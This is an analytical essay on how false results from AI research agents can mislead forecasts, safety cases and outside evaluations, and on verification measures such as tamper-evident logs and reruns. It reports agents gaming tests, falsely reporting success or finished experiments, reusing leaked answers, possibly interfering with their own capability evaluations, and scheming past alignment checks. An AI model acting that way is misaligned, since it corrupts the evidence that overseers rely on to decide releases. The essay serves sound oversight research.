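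Because the investigation was confidential, people kept citing the paper while MIT looked into it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a report from Congress's research service, dated 27 March 2025, and a European Central Bank publication, dated 1 April, among the works that cited it. By then the professors had taken their concerns to MIT's disciplinary committee. They said they went public because the paper was affecting "discussions and projections about the effects of AI on science". They did not name a projection that had changed, and a forecaster of AI progress would have had reason to give a study of materials science only modest weight. But the case shows that a result about AI's effect on research can reach official publications within months without being replicated, and that expert readers may accept it if it is plausible and fills a gap in the evidence.

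### Rerunning an agent's work

Nobody could rerun Toner-Rodgers's experiment because nobody could identify the company it depended on. An AI agent's experiment is usually a program, so anyone who has the files can run it again.

SCORE gives an idea of how much shared data and code help. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. When other researchers repeated the original analysis, they got at least approximately the same result for 91% of the papers that shared both data and code, but for only 38% of those whose dataset they had to rebuild from public sources. AI research systems start from a better position, since most of those that Ding and colleagues examined came with public code, though not always with the records needed to repeat a particular run.

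Rerunning the same program would expose a number that no experiment had produced, and often one copied from the wrong run. But it would miss a loophole in the test, because the program would exploit the loophole again and return the same inflated score. To catch that, someone has to change the test, rewrite the program from scratch or try the method on new data. In a similar check, the SCORE project asked at least five analysts to examine each of 100 datasets in their own way. Only 34% of the new analyses closely matched the original result, although 74% supported the same conclusion.

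AI systems rarely get this stronger kind of check. Ding and colleagues identified nine systems that run the whole cycle of experiment and revision without a person. Seven check their results only by mechanical reruns, and one has only its makers' claims to support its results. The ninth had external validation, but it predates language-model agents.

Replication is also limited by time and compute. The Open Science Collaboration needed about three years to repeat 100 studies. An agent could repeat 100 small machine learning experiments much faster, but larger experiments require far more compute. Each agent in Epoch AI's InnovationEval had 3,000 GPU-hours for a single research problem, and a company is unlikely to repeat a full-scale training run to check one ingredient.

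The larger difference from human science is that the second researcher may be a copy of the first. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one idea in five works, and that an agent reports success for 90% of the ideas that work and 20% of those that don't. One reported success makes it 53% likely that the idea works. If a second agent with the same error rates but independent errors also reports success, the chance rises to 84%. If the second agent shares the first one's faults so completely that it always gives the same answer, the chance stays at 53%. For two agents built on the same model, the chance will be somewhere between 53% and 84%, and it may be closer to 53% if they can see each other's work, since cheating can spread between agents.

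### Whether output can outrun correction

Chauhan argues that AI could make publication bias grow faster. An AI system that reads the published literature learns from a record that leaves out failures. It then searches for papers that resemble its hypothesis, so it mostly finds support. It writes up the evidence as a tidier story than the evidence warrants, and an automated reviewer biased toward confident, novel claims selects that story for the next round.

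Ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use, is Chauhan's main example. Psychologists published many positive studies of it before a large replication across many laboratories found little support. An agent that retrieved only the early studies could, without inventing anything, propose a well-referenced research programme on an effect that probably doesn't exist. If several agents did so, and later ones cited the earlier ones, their papers would look like independent confirmation.

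Chauhan's *Dead Science Walking* is a position paper with no measurements of its own. Its central quantity, the "null result gap", is the share of published claims that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan subtracts the 36% replication rate from an assumed 92% and gets 0.56. The newer SCORE figures would give about 0.40 for the social sciences as a whole. Chauhan then multiplies the gap by 1.4 for searching, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated review, or 2.18 in total. These factors are rough guesses based on other people's studies of related biases. For psychology the product is 1.22, but a difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so Chauhan calls it an index. A forecaster therefore can't use it to correct an estimate.

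The claim about speed doesn't depend on those numbers, and it can be made more precise. What matters is how fast output grows compared with how long correction takes. If output doubles every *T* months and a false result survives for *D* months before someone corrects it, the share of all results so far that are too recent to have been corrected is

1 − 2^(−D/T).

Xu and colleagues found that trials were retracted a median of 21 months after publication. In a literature that grows by 5% a year, about 8% of all results are less than 21 months old. If output doubles every year, that share rises to about 70%. Readers would then mostly see work that was too new to have been corrected, even if the agents made no more mistakes than people do.

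Shortening the delay has just as large an effect. If someone reran every result within a week, only about 1% would be awaiting correction at any time, even with output doubling every year. Cheap reruns could therefore make AI research more reliable than the human literature, if somebody does them and they can detect the faults. Current practice in science gives little reason to assume either. The 21-month figure covers only trials that journals eventually retracted, and a false result that nobody checks stays in the record for good.

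## Safety cases that rest on evidence produced by AI

Companies increasingly justify releasing a model with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. AI systems now produce some of that evidence and help to check it. If a false result leads a company to release a dangerous model, the company may be unable to undo the harm, whereas a forecaster can revise a forecast once someone corrects the result.

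### Claim, argument and evidence

AI researchers borrowed the idea from safety-critical engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes an early paper on AI safety cases, which noted that six British industries used them. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024, and its researchers have since published templates. One template is for an inability argument, which holds that a model can't do a particular kind of harm. A very short one might look like this:

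- The claim is that the model cannot automate AI research.
- The argument is that any model able to do so would score at least 60% on a certain set of research tasks.
- The evidence is that this model scored 35%.

The evidence would be wrong if the model scored 35% only because a bug crashed half its runs, and the argument would be wrong if a model could automate research without doing well on these tasks. False results from agents can undermine both the evidence and the argument, since a company has to choose a threshold like 60% by studying how earlier models' scores related to their real abilities.

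Real cases have many more parts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about one danger, misalignment in high-stakes settings. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Some of the claims are about what the models can do in secret, some are about how likely they are to be misaligned, and others are about whether Anthropic's safeguards would limit the damage. Several claims have sub-claims.

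*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that safety cases about alignment borrow the name and basic idea from older industries but leave out much of the established practice. In those industries, a safety case covers the whole life of a system, including how its operators will deal with hazards that appear later. AI companies have reason to do the same. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and retroactively changed its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. There is no sign that an AI agent caused the gap, but Anthropic relied for months on a safeguard that was weaker than it believed.

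### False alarms and false assurance

The effect of a false result depends on what the safety case uses it for. In an inability argument, an inflated capability score makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the company may delay a release or pay for safeguards it doesn't need. That would be wasteful but not catastrophic. An understated score could lead the company to release a model it should have held back.

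For a safeguard, the directions are reversed.

| What the result measures | If the result is too high | If the result is too low |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability | False alarm | False assurance |
| How well a safeguard or alignment method works | False assurance | False alarm |

METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways, and the choice of score could decide a safety case. Suppose a company will release a model only if its time horizon is below 40 hours. Under METR's usual rule, which counts gamed runs as failures, the model scores 11.3 hours and passes. If METR excludes those runs or counts them as successes, the model fails. The usual rule helps forecasters avoid overestimating a model's abilities, but using it in a safety case makes release more likely.

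Capability scores can also be too low because the testers didn't elicit the model's full ability. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Claude Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) as with the standard one, according to its system card. A safety case based only on the score from the standard scaffold would have understated what the model could do for someone with better software.

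Small errors in safeguard results can be dangerous. If an agent reports that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests when it actually blocks 90%, the score is only nine points too high, but ten times as many dangerous requests get through as the report implies.

A company may use a capability score to support a claim about safety. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions. A company that saw only the high scores might put such a model in charge of monitoring other agents or reviewing safety research, which require the judgement that the scores don't measure. If the scores were also inflated, they would give the company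 false assurance about a safeguard.

A score can also serve as a baseline. Suppose a company argues that a new model is safe because it scored 62 and an older model that has caused no harm scored 60. If the older model gamed the test and would otherwise have scored 45, the true gap is 17 points and the argument fails. The acceleration factor has the same weakness, since exaggerating past progress makes the present speed-up look smaller.

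Even a false alarm can lead to false assurance later. If models keep crossing a danger threshold and no danger follows, staff will reasonably start to doubt the test. They may then raise the threshold or rely on something less exact, and could miss a real danger as a result.

### Claude Opus 4.6's part in its own evaluation

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out this ability, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought a sufficiently powerful scaffold would bring it close.

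This is weak evidence for an inability claim. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, a result of zero would be compatible with about 17% of the staff disagreeing. The same demonstrations and anecdotes, including agents' accounts of their own work, may also have influenced all 16.

In the system card, Anthropic also said that using Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own evaluations carried a risk, because a misaligned model could interfere with the measurement of its abilities. Anthropic thought the risk was small because it considered models trained in its standard way unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

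Critics replied that the second reason is circular. Anthropic looked for dangerous goals in the model using evaluations that the model had worked on. The critics also complained that Anthropic promised to monitor the problem and develop mitigations without describing any.

The reasoning isn't entirely circular, because the first reason rests on what Anthropic knows about its training methods, and outside groups, including the AI Security Institute, also tested the model. A more serious weakness is that both reasons concern only a model with harmful goals, and a model can break a test without having any goals. When Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check its own experiments, the program reported that all of them had finished, although four had never started. A similar mistake in a test of dangerous abilities could make a model look weaker than it is, and hurried staff might accept the change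 without understanding it. Nobody has shown that this happened with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's reasons don't rule it out.

Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it sensibly prepared the sabotage risk report that its policy required for models above that threshold. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version. When a measurement is this ambiguous, a company can avoid depending on it by making the safety case required for the worse result.

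METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's broader risk report from the same month, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The risk may still have been very low, since a safety case can reach a true conclusion without giving readers enough reason to believe it.

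### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

By August, Anthropic had replaced its threshold for automated research with one based on speed. As Cotra explains it, a model crosses the new threshold if two conditions hold. Anthropic's overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from extra computing power or other inputs.

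According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI in the public version of its August report, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The company still rated the risk as "low", but with less conviction than before, according to the blog post on the report, because the models had become too capable for Anthropic's best task-based tests.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR read a private version of the report and saw other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

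The private version was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

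A rough calculation shows that the two descriptions are close. If the estimate of 1.97 is as uncertain, on a logarithmic scale, as METR's later estimate of 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8), there is a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. That figure holds only if false results did not distort the estimate.

| Best estimate after correction | Chance that the factor was above 2 |
|---|---|
| 1.79 (the original was 10% too high) | 25% |
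| 1.97 (no correction) | 46% |
| 2.17 (10% higher than the original) | 69% |

An error of 10% in either direction would matter a great deal to anyone who treated the threshold as a yes-or-no question, but less to someone who weighed the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed one. If those harms are *F* and *M*, raising the alarm is worthwhile when the chance of having crossed the threshold is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If that chance is 25%, a missed alarm must be more than three times as harmful as a false one to justify raising the alarm, which is easy to believe when the warning is about AI research running out of control.

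Inflated benchmark scores would mean the true factor was lower than estimated, which would make Anthropic's public statement more accurate. If the statement gave false assurance, the likelier cause is that Anthropic said firmly that the factor was below 2 when its estimate was uncertain and near 2. An auditor who checked the numbers but not the wording would have missed this.

According to Cotra, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After METR published its acceleration estimate, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it.

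### Checks that fail together

A company can run several checks on a model, but the checks may share errors, as similar agents do when they repeat an experiment. If each of three checks would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, and they fail independently, all three would miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each check's errors come from one shared cause, such as a false result that all three rely on.

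1. The shared cause occurs 5% of the time, and then every check fails.
2. In the other 95% of cases, each check fails independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. This keeps each check's overall error rate at 10%.
3. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%.

So the combined check is about 50 times less reliable than it looks, even though no individual check has become worse. Adding more checks of the same kind barely helps.

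| Share of each check's errors from the common cause | Three checks all fail | Ten checks all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | One in ten billion |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Anthropic's August report contains an argument of this sort. One of its main claims is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each is weaker than the conclusion. Such misalignment is "unlikely" according to two of them and "somewhat unlikely" according to the other two. Weaker pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they could fail separately. If models recognise tests more often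 than Anthropic thinks, the current models' test results would look too good, and so might Anthropic's experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

Outside reviewers can also inherit a company's errors. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own over ten working days. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the alignment part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while the company reviewed the text. Such reviewers can catch a weak argument, as METR did with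 Anthropic's February risk report, but they would probably miss a false number in the company's data.

The August report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment. Claude may catch mistakes that tired staff miss. However, it belongs to the same family as the models being assessed, so it could share the blind spots of any Claude model that helped produce the evidence.

### Automated alignment research

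Companies hope to use AI for much more of this work. Under one plan, agents would do the research needed to make the next generation of models safe, gather evidence that the research had worked, and hand over to that generation, which would do the same for its successor. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that this could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments. They think ordinary mistakes would be enough to cause this, so they set aside the possibility that a model could sabotage safety research on purpose.

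Bowkis and colleagues begin by contrasting research on capability with research on alignment. A company that wants a more capable model can train one and measure its performance. It can't test a very powerful model's alignment as directly, because it can't safely give the model a chance to cause a disaster and see what happens. It has to test something related, such as honesty in artificial situations, and then judge how well the result applies to real ones. They call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear standard of success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways.

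People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test of whether a model is scheming as "scheming_test.py", and the model would learn from the name that it was being tested. The volume of work could also overwhelm reviewers, and some of the arguments might eventually be too difficult for them to understand.

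The assessment could be wrong even if every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten agent-written papers that each provide some evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, and that each paper's favourable result is twice as likely if it isn't.

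- If the papers are independent, ten favourable results are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one, and the chance of scheming falls to 0.02%.
- If there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a wrong theory would make all ten papers favourable whatever the model was like, the chance of scheming falls only to 2.5%.

The second figure is about a hundred times the first. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would reduce it only to 2.4%, while a single good test of the theory could reduce it much further. Comparing papers in pairs won't always reveal the problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers in a group can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated.

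The risk would grow with repeated handovers. If each generation has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe successor, the chance that at least one of ten handovers goes wrong is about 40%. Every later assessment would then rest on evidence from an unsafe model.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than a measurement, and the evidence they cite for current models is mixed. Developers report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents misreport when a task is too hard, and alignment research may contain many such tasks. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch. With today's models, developers can also learn from mistakes in real use before the stakes get very high. The argument is strongest for models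 that are more capable than the people supervising them.

Some evidence suggests that automated alignment research can work on narrower problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to train away one known fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents did no better when they started from the human ideas.

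The comparison somewhat favors the agents because it sets their best methods against ideas that people had only one chance to get right. Searching for the best score also makes a false result more likely. The paper mentions, for example, that a method could secretly use benchmark data and still pass the automated review required before it runs. A model trained on the test could then look much safer without having become safer outside it.

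Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" and acknowledges that the evaluations are only proxies for real misalignment, that the new training may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training. These are the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise. The experiment therefore supports using agents to repair known faults that people can test for, but it provides much less evidence about whether agents can establish that a model has no unknown faults.

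Bowkis and colleagues see two main approaches. Developers could train agents on similar research questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, or they could break hard judgements into smaller ones that people can check. Neither approach yet solves the problem of combining pieces of evidence that share errors. For that problem, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people could examine closely. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those experiments alone, and its success would show how much of the original research the experiments had preserved. But if all the original research had the same flaw, a faithful condensation would preserve the flaw too, and the human reviewers would still have to find it.

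## Independent verification before results are used

The number of flaws reviewers find depends largely on what they can see. If they have only an agent's finished paper, they can check little more than whether its numbers are consistent. Someone should be able to answer four questions about a result before it is used in a forecast or a policy.

- Did the experiment take place, and did it return this number? A program can compare the report with the execution logs on the day the agent hands it in.
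- How many other runs were there? Answering this takes a complete record, which software outside the agent's control has to keep from the start.
- Does the score measure what the report claims? Someone has to read the code and try changing the test.
- Does the finding hold elsewhere, for example in a larger model? That takes new experiments, preferably by another team.

A logged run may be enough verification for a result that shifts a forecast by a week, but a result that decides whether a company releases a model should get a new experiment, run by people who neither produced the result nor gain from it. Logging has to be set up before the agent starts work, because auditors can rerun a program later but can't recover unlogged runs.

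### What each measure catches

| Measure | What it can catch | Main cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing code, seeds and logs | Fabrication, methods that differ from their description | Loss of secrecy | Anything that nobody reads |
| Tracing each number to its run | Fabrication, misattribution | Small, if the files exist | Bugs, test gaming, discarded runs |
| Rerunning by another party | Fabrication and, with new seeds, lucky results | As much computing as the original run | Loopholes and bugs in the same program |
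| Fresh or secret test items | Contamination, some test gaming | Writing the items (about $180,000 for GSM1k) | Flaws that the new items share with the old |
| Fixing the analysis and reporting every run | Selective reporting | Less freedom to follow surprises | Runs outside the logging system |
| Scoring under several treatments of cheating | Conclusions that depend on how evaluators count gamed runs | Almost none | Gaming that nobody detected |

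Most of these measures rely on the logs, so it matters who writes them. An agent that can edit its logs can make them match its paper. A laboratory can prevent this by having separate software record every run and link the entries with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes at all. The fingerprint of entry *i* is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

where H is the hash function. Altering or deleting one entry therefore changes every later fingerprint. If the laboratory publishes the latest fingerprint each week, it reveals nothing about its experiments, but an auditor who sees the logs a year later can recompute the chain and confirm that nobody has rewritten them. This would suit companies with trade secrets. It doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it.

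The "Robot Scientist" systems, which ran yeast experiments two decades ago, stored their hypotheses and the origin of each result in machine-readable form, according to a survey by Ding and colleagues. By contrast, most systems built on language models come without the seeds or traces needed to repeat a run, and only 38% of the systems in the survey reported any method for checking that a finding was new.

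Whether a rerun should reuse the original seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices, depends on the purpose of the rerun. In the earlier example, a training recipe averaged 70%, but the best of eight runs scored 71.4%. Rerunning the program with the winning seed would give about 71.4% again and appear to confirm the claim, but it would show only that the program produced that number. Eight runs with new seeds would average about 70%, with a standard error of 0.35 points, which would show that the higher score was luck.

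Reruns can also take much less compute than the original search, because the checker only has to test the reported result. If an agent tried 200 ideas once each and reported one, rerunning that one eight times takes 4% of the original compute, assuming all runs are the same size. The exception is a claim about a full-scale training run, which hardly anyone has the resources to repeat.

For routine work, a laboratory can check a random sample. If an auditor examines *n* results and finds none false, the overall rate of false results is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence. With 30 clean results, that limit is about 9.5%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299. This assumes errors are independent, so the sample should come from many separate projects.

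Secret tests can be used to check research claims as well as models. An outside party can hold the test data, accept the agent's finished method and return one score. If the agent can submit as often as it likes, it can keep its luckiest score, and the secrecy is of little use. Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI discovered the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by having engineers read the problems, which outsiders can't do with a hidden test. Publishing the questions after a test is retired would be a reasonable compromise.

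Fixing the analysis in advance reduces the risk of false positives from trying many analyses. An agent that tries 20 independent analyses of data containing no real effect has a 64% chance of finding at least one that is significant at the usual 5% level. Human researchers usually address this by preregistering their analysis, but an agent can finish a small experiment in an hour and write the plan afterwards, so a laboratory would have to require the plan before releasing the computing power. Where experts disagree about the right analysis, it is better to publish the results of all the reasonable ones, as METR did in its estimates of Anthropic's acceleration.

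Publishing separate scores for different ways of counting cheating follows the same principle. By publishing three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned readers not to rely on any one figure. This took little extra work because METR had already run the tasks. A policy that uses such scores should specify beforehand which one counts, so that the company can't choose after seeing them.

### Why proofs are easier to check

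In mathematics, an outsider can check an AI's result without trusting the AI, its maker or an evaluator. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

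Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and results it has already checked. A small core of the program does this checking. If the agent had invented a step, Lean would reject the file, even if the step looked convincing to a reader. People still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly states the conjecture and that the file doesn't assume anything extra, but this is far less work than following the proof.

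Experiments are harder to verify than proofs. A proof file contains everything needed to establish the theorem, but an experimental report only describes a run on someone's computers, and reading it can't establish that the run happened. Repeating the run takes as much compute as the original, whereas checking a proof takes far less work than finding it. Even a perfect rerun shows only what happens under the same conditions, while a forecaster usually wants to know whether a training method will help the next, larger model.

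Ding and colleagues rank the available checks, with formal proof at the top, executable tests and physical experiments below it, and human judgement and models' opinions near the bottom. AlphaTensor, an AI system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, is near the top because it accepts only algebraically valid methods. Physical experiments still leave room for mistaken claims. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, mixed real chemicals and made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them. Executable tests can fail too, as Sakana AI learned when its agent's program passed one by reusing an answer left in memory.

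A checker like Lean also gives companies a reliable signal of success when they train models on proofs. AI may therefore improve faster in mathematics than in fields that have no such checker. A forecaster who counts only machine-checked results will have trustworthy evidence, but from an unrepresentative field.

### The terms outside evaluators work under

Programs can't check most of the evidence inside an AI company, so people have to, with the company's permission. METR has published more than most about the conditions of such checks. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR gave each participating company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. The terms have varied since then.

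| METR's work | The company's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Approve disclosure of non-public information | METR published a joint report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Review and approve the post | METR changed none of its conclusions |
| Misalignment in Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic made no redactions |
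| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. They informally agreed that OpenAI would check for trade secrets without interfering with the conclusions, and METR reports that OpenAI kept to this. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore says the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability". It still supports such arrangements as a way to develop outside evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

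By November the terms had improved in one respect, because METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. Readers could so see where they were relying on METR's word. That right doesn't help when a company leaves evidence out from the start. Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, but METR had no specific redactions to comment on when it reviewed the report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

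Money is a smaller problem than access. METR is funded by donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, though several AI companies have given it access and free tokens. It took no payment for the November assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR could report this but not prevent it, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

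Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. In financial auditing, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

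METR has published findings that an evaluator eager to please Anthropic would have avoided, which makes its closeness to the company less worrying. It judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and later that the company had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have the backing of a regulator.

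A dispute in the British Parliament shows how this limits verification. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing material could help other developers speed up. White accepted "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish evidence but no reason to keep it from a committee. Mowshowitz recommends that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

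A copy would let the committee's advisers test METR's reasoning but not the data, because Anthropic gave METR the scores for unreleased models. Someone would need to rerun the tests or inspect the original logs to check those scores.

Secrecy can also weaken an evaluator's internal checks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a code name. This protects companies from leaks, but presumably leaves fewer colleagues who can spot a mistake.

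### Auditors, standards and legal duties

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise and holding no equity in the company they assess. The announcement concerns models and safety practices. An evaluator with employee-like access could also check a random sample of agents' research results, but the pledge doesn't clearly require this.

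The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, is weaker because it promises outside testing only "where appropriate", which leaves room to decide against testing. The official text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports a promise of shutdown mechanisms and a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the agreement is too weak.

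Voluntary scrutiny can also stop. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

Evaluators have begun to write standards for their own work. METR contributed to two, STREAM and AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page. STREAM covers how companies report evaluations in the documents they publish with a model, so it could expose a missing baseline or an unexplained score. It wasn't written for the thousands of internal experiments that shape a company's view of its own progress. The checklist from Ding and colleagues fits research results better, though its use is voluntary. It lists what an agent's makers should disclose, the failure each disclosure guards against, and the minimum acceptable evidence.

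The law mostly covers models too. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It bans materially false statements about such risks but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that honestly repeated an agent's false result could well fall under that exemption. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use qualified outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Neither the act nor the code would cover a false claim about a training method unless the claim affected a risk assessment.

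An older proposal from METR comes closer to what forecasters need. In its March 2025 comments on the US government's AI action plan, METR recommended measuring how far the leading American developers had automated their research. A government office with legal access could compare companies using the same definitions, whereas forecasters now have only one detailed assessment, which covers a single company. White's letter to the committee mentions Amodei's call for a legal limit on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Such a limit would require this kind of measurement, because regulators can't enforce a limit on something that only the company can measure.

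Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a good argument that talk of auditing is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or reject. Cotra wants them to publish their evidence so that researchers can argue about the methods before anyone turns them into a standard.

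That argument is convincing for claims about alignment, but it applies much less to whether a run took place, returned a certain number and was the only one of its kind. An auditor with the logs can answer those questions today, so audits of research results could start well before anyone agrees on how to audit safety.

### What forecasters can do alone

Forecasters can't compel a company to open its logs, but they can show how much of a forecast depends on logs they haven't seen. The easiest step is to label each input with who ran the experiment, who has seen the underlying work, whether AI agents produced or graded that work, and whether anyone has repeated the experiment. Labels also expose double counting. For example, several of the methods behind Lifland and colleagues' November forecasts relied on Anthropic's data.

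The next step is to run the forecast with and without the unverified inputs. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the historical pace, and a forecaster estimates the acceleration factor from three sources. The estimates are 1.4 from outside testers' scores, 1.9 from a company's internal scores and 3 from a staff survey. The forecaster weights them 50%, 30% and 20%, averages them on a logarithmic scale and assumes the pace stays constant. If the forecaster removes a source, the others keep their relative weights.

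| Inputs used | Acceleration factor | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.79 | 2.2 years |
| Without the internal scores | 1.74 | 2.3 years |
| Without the staff survey | 1.57 | 2.5 years |
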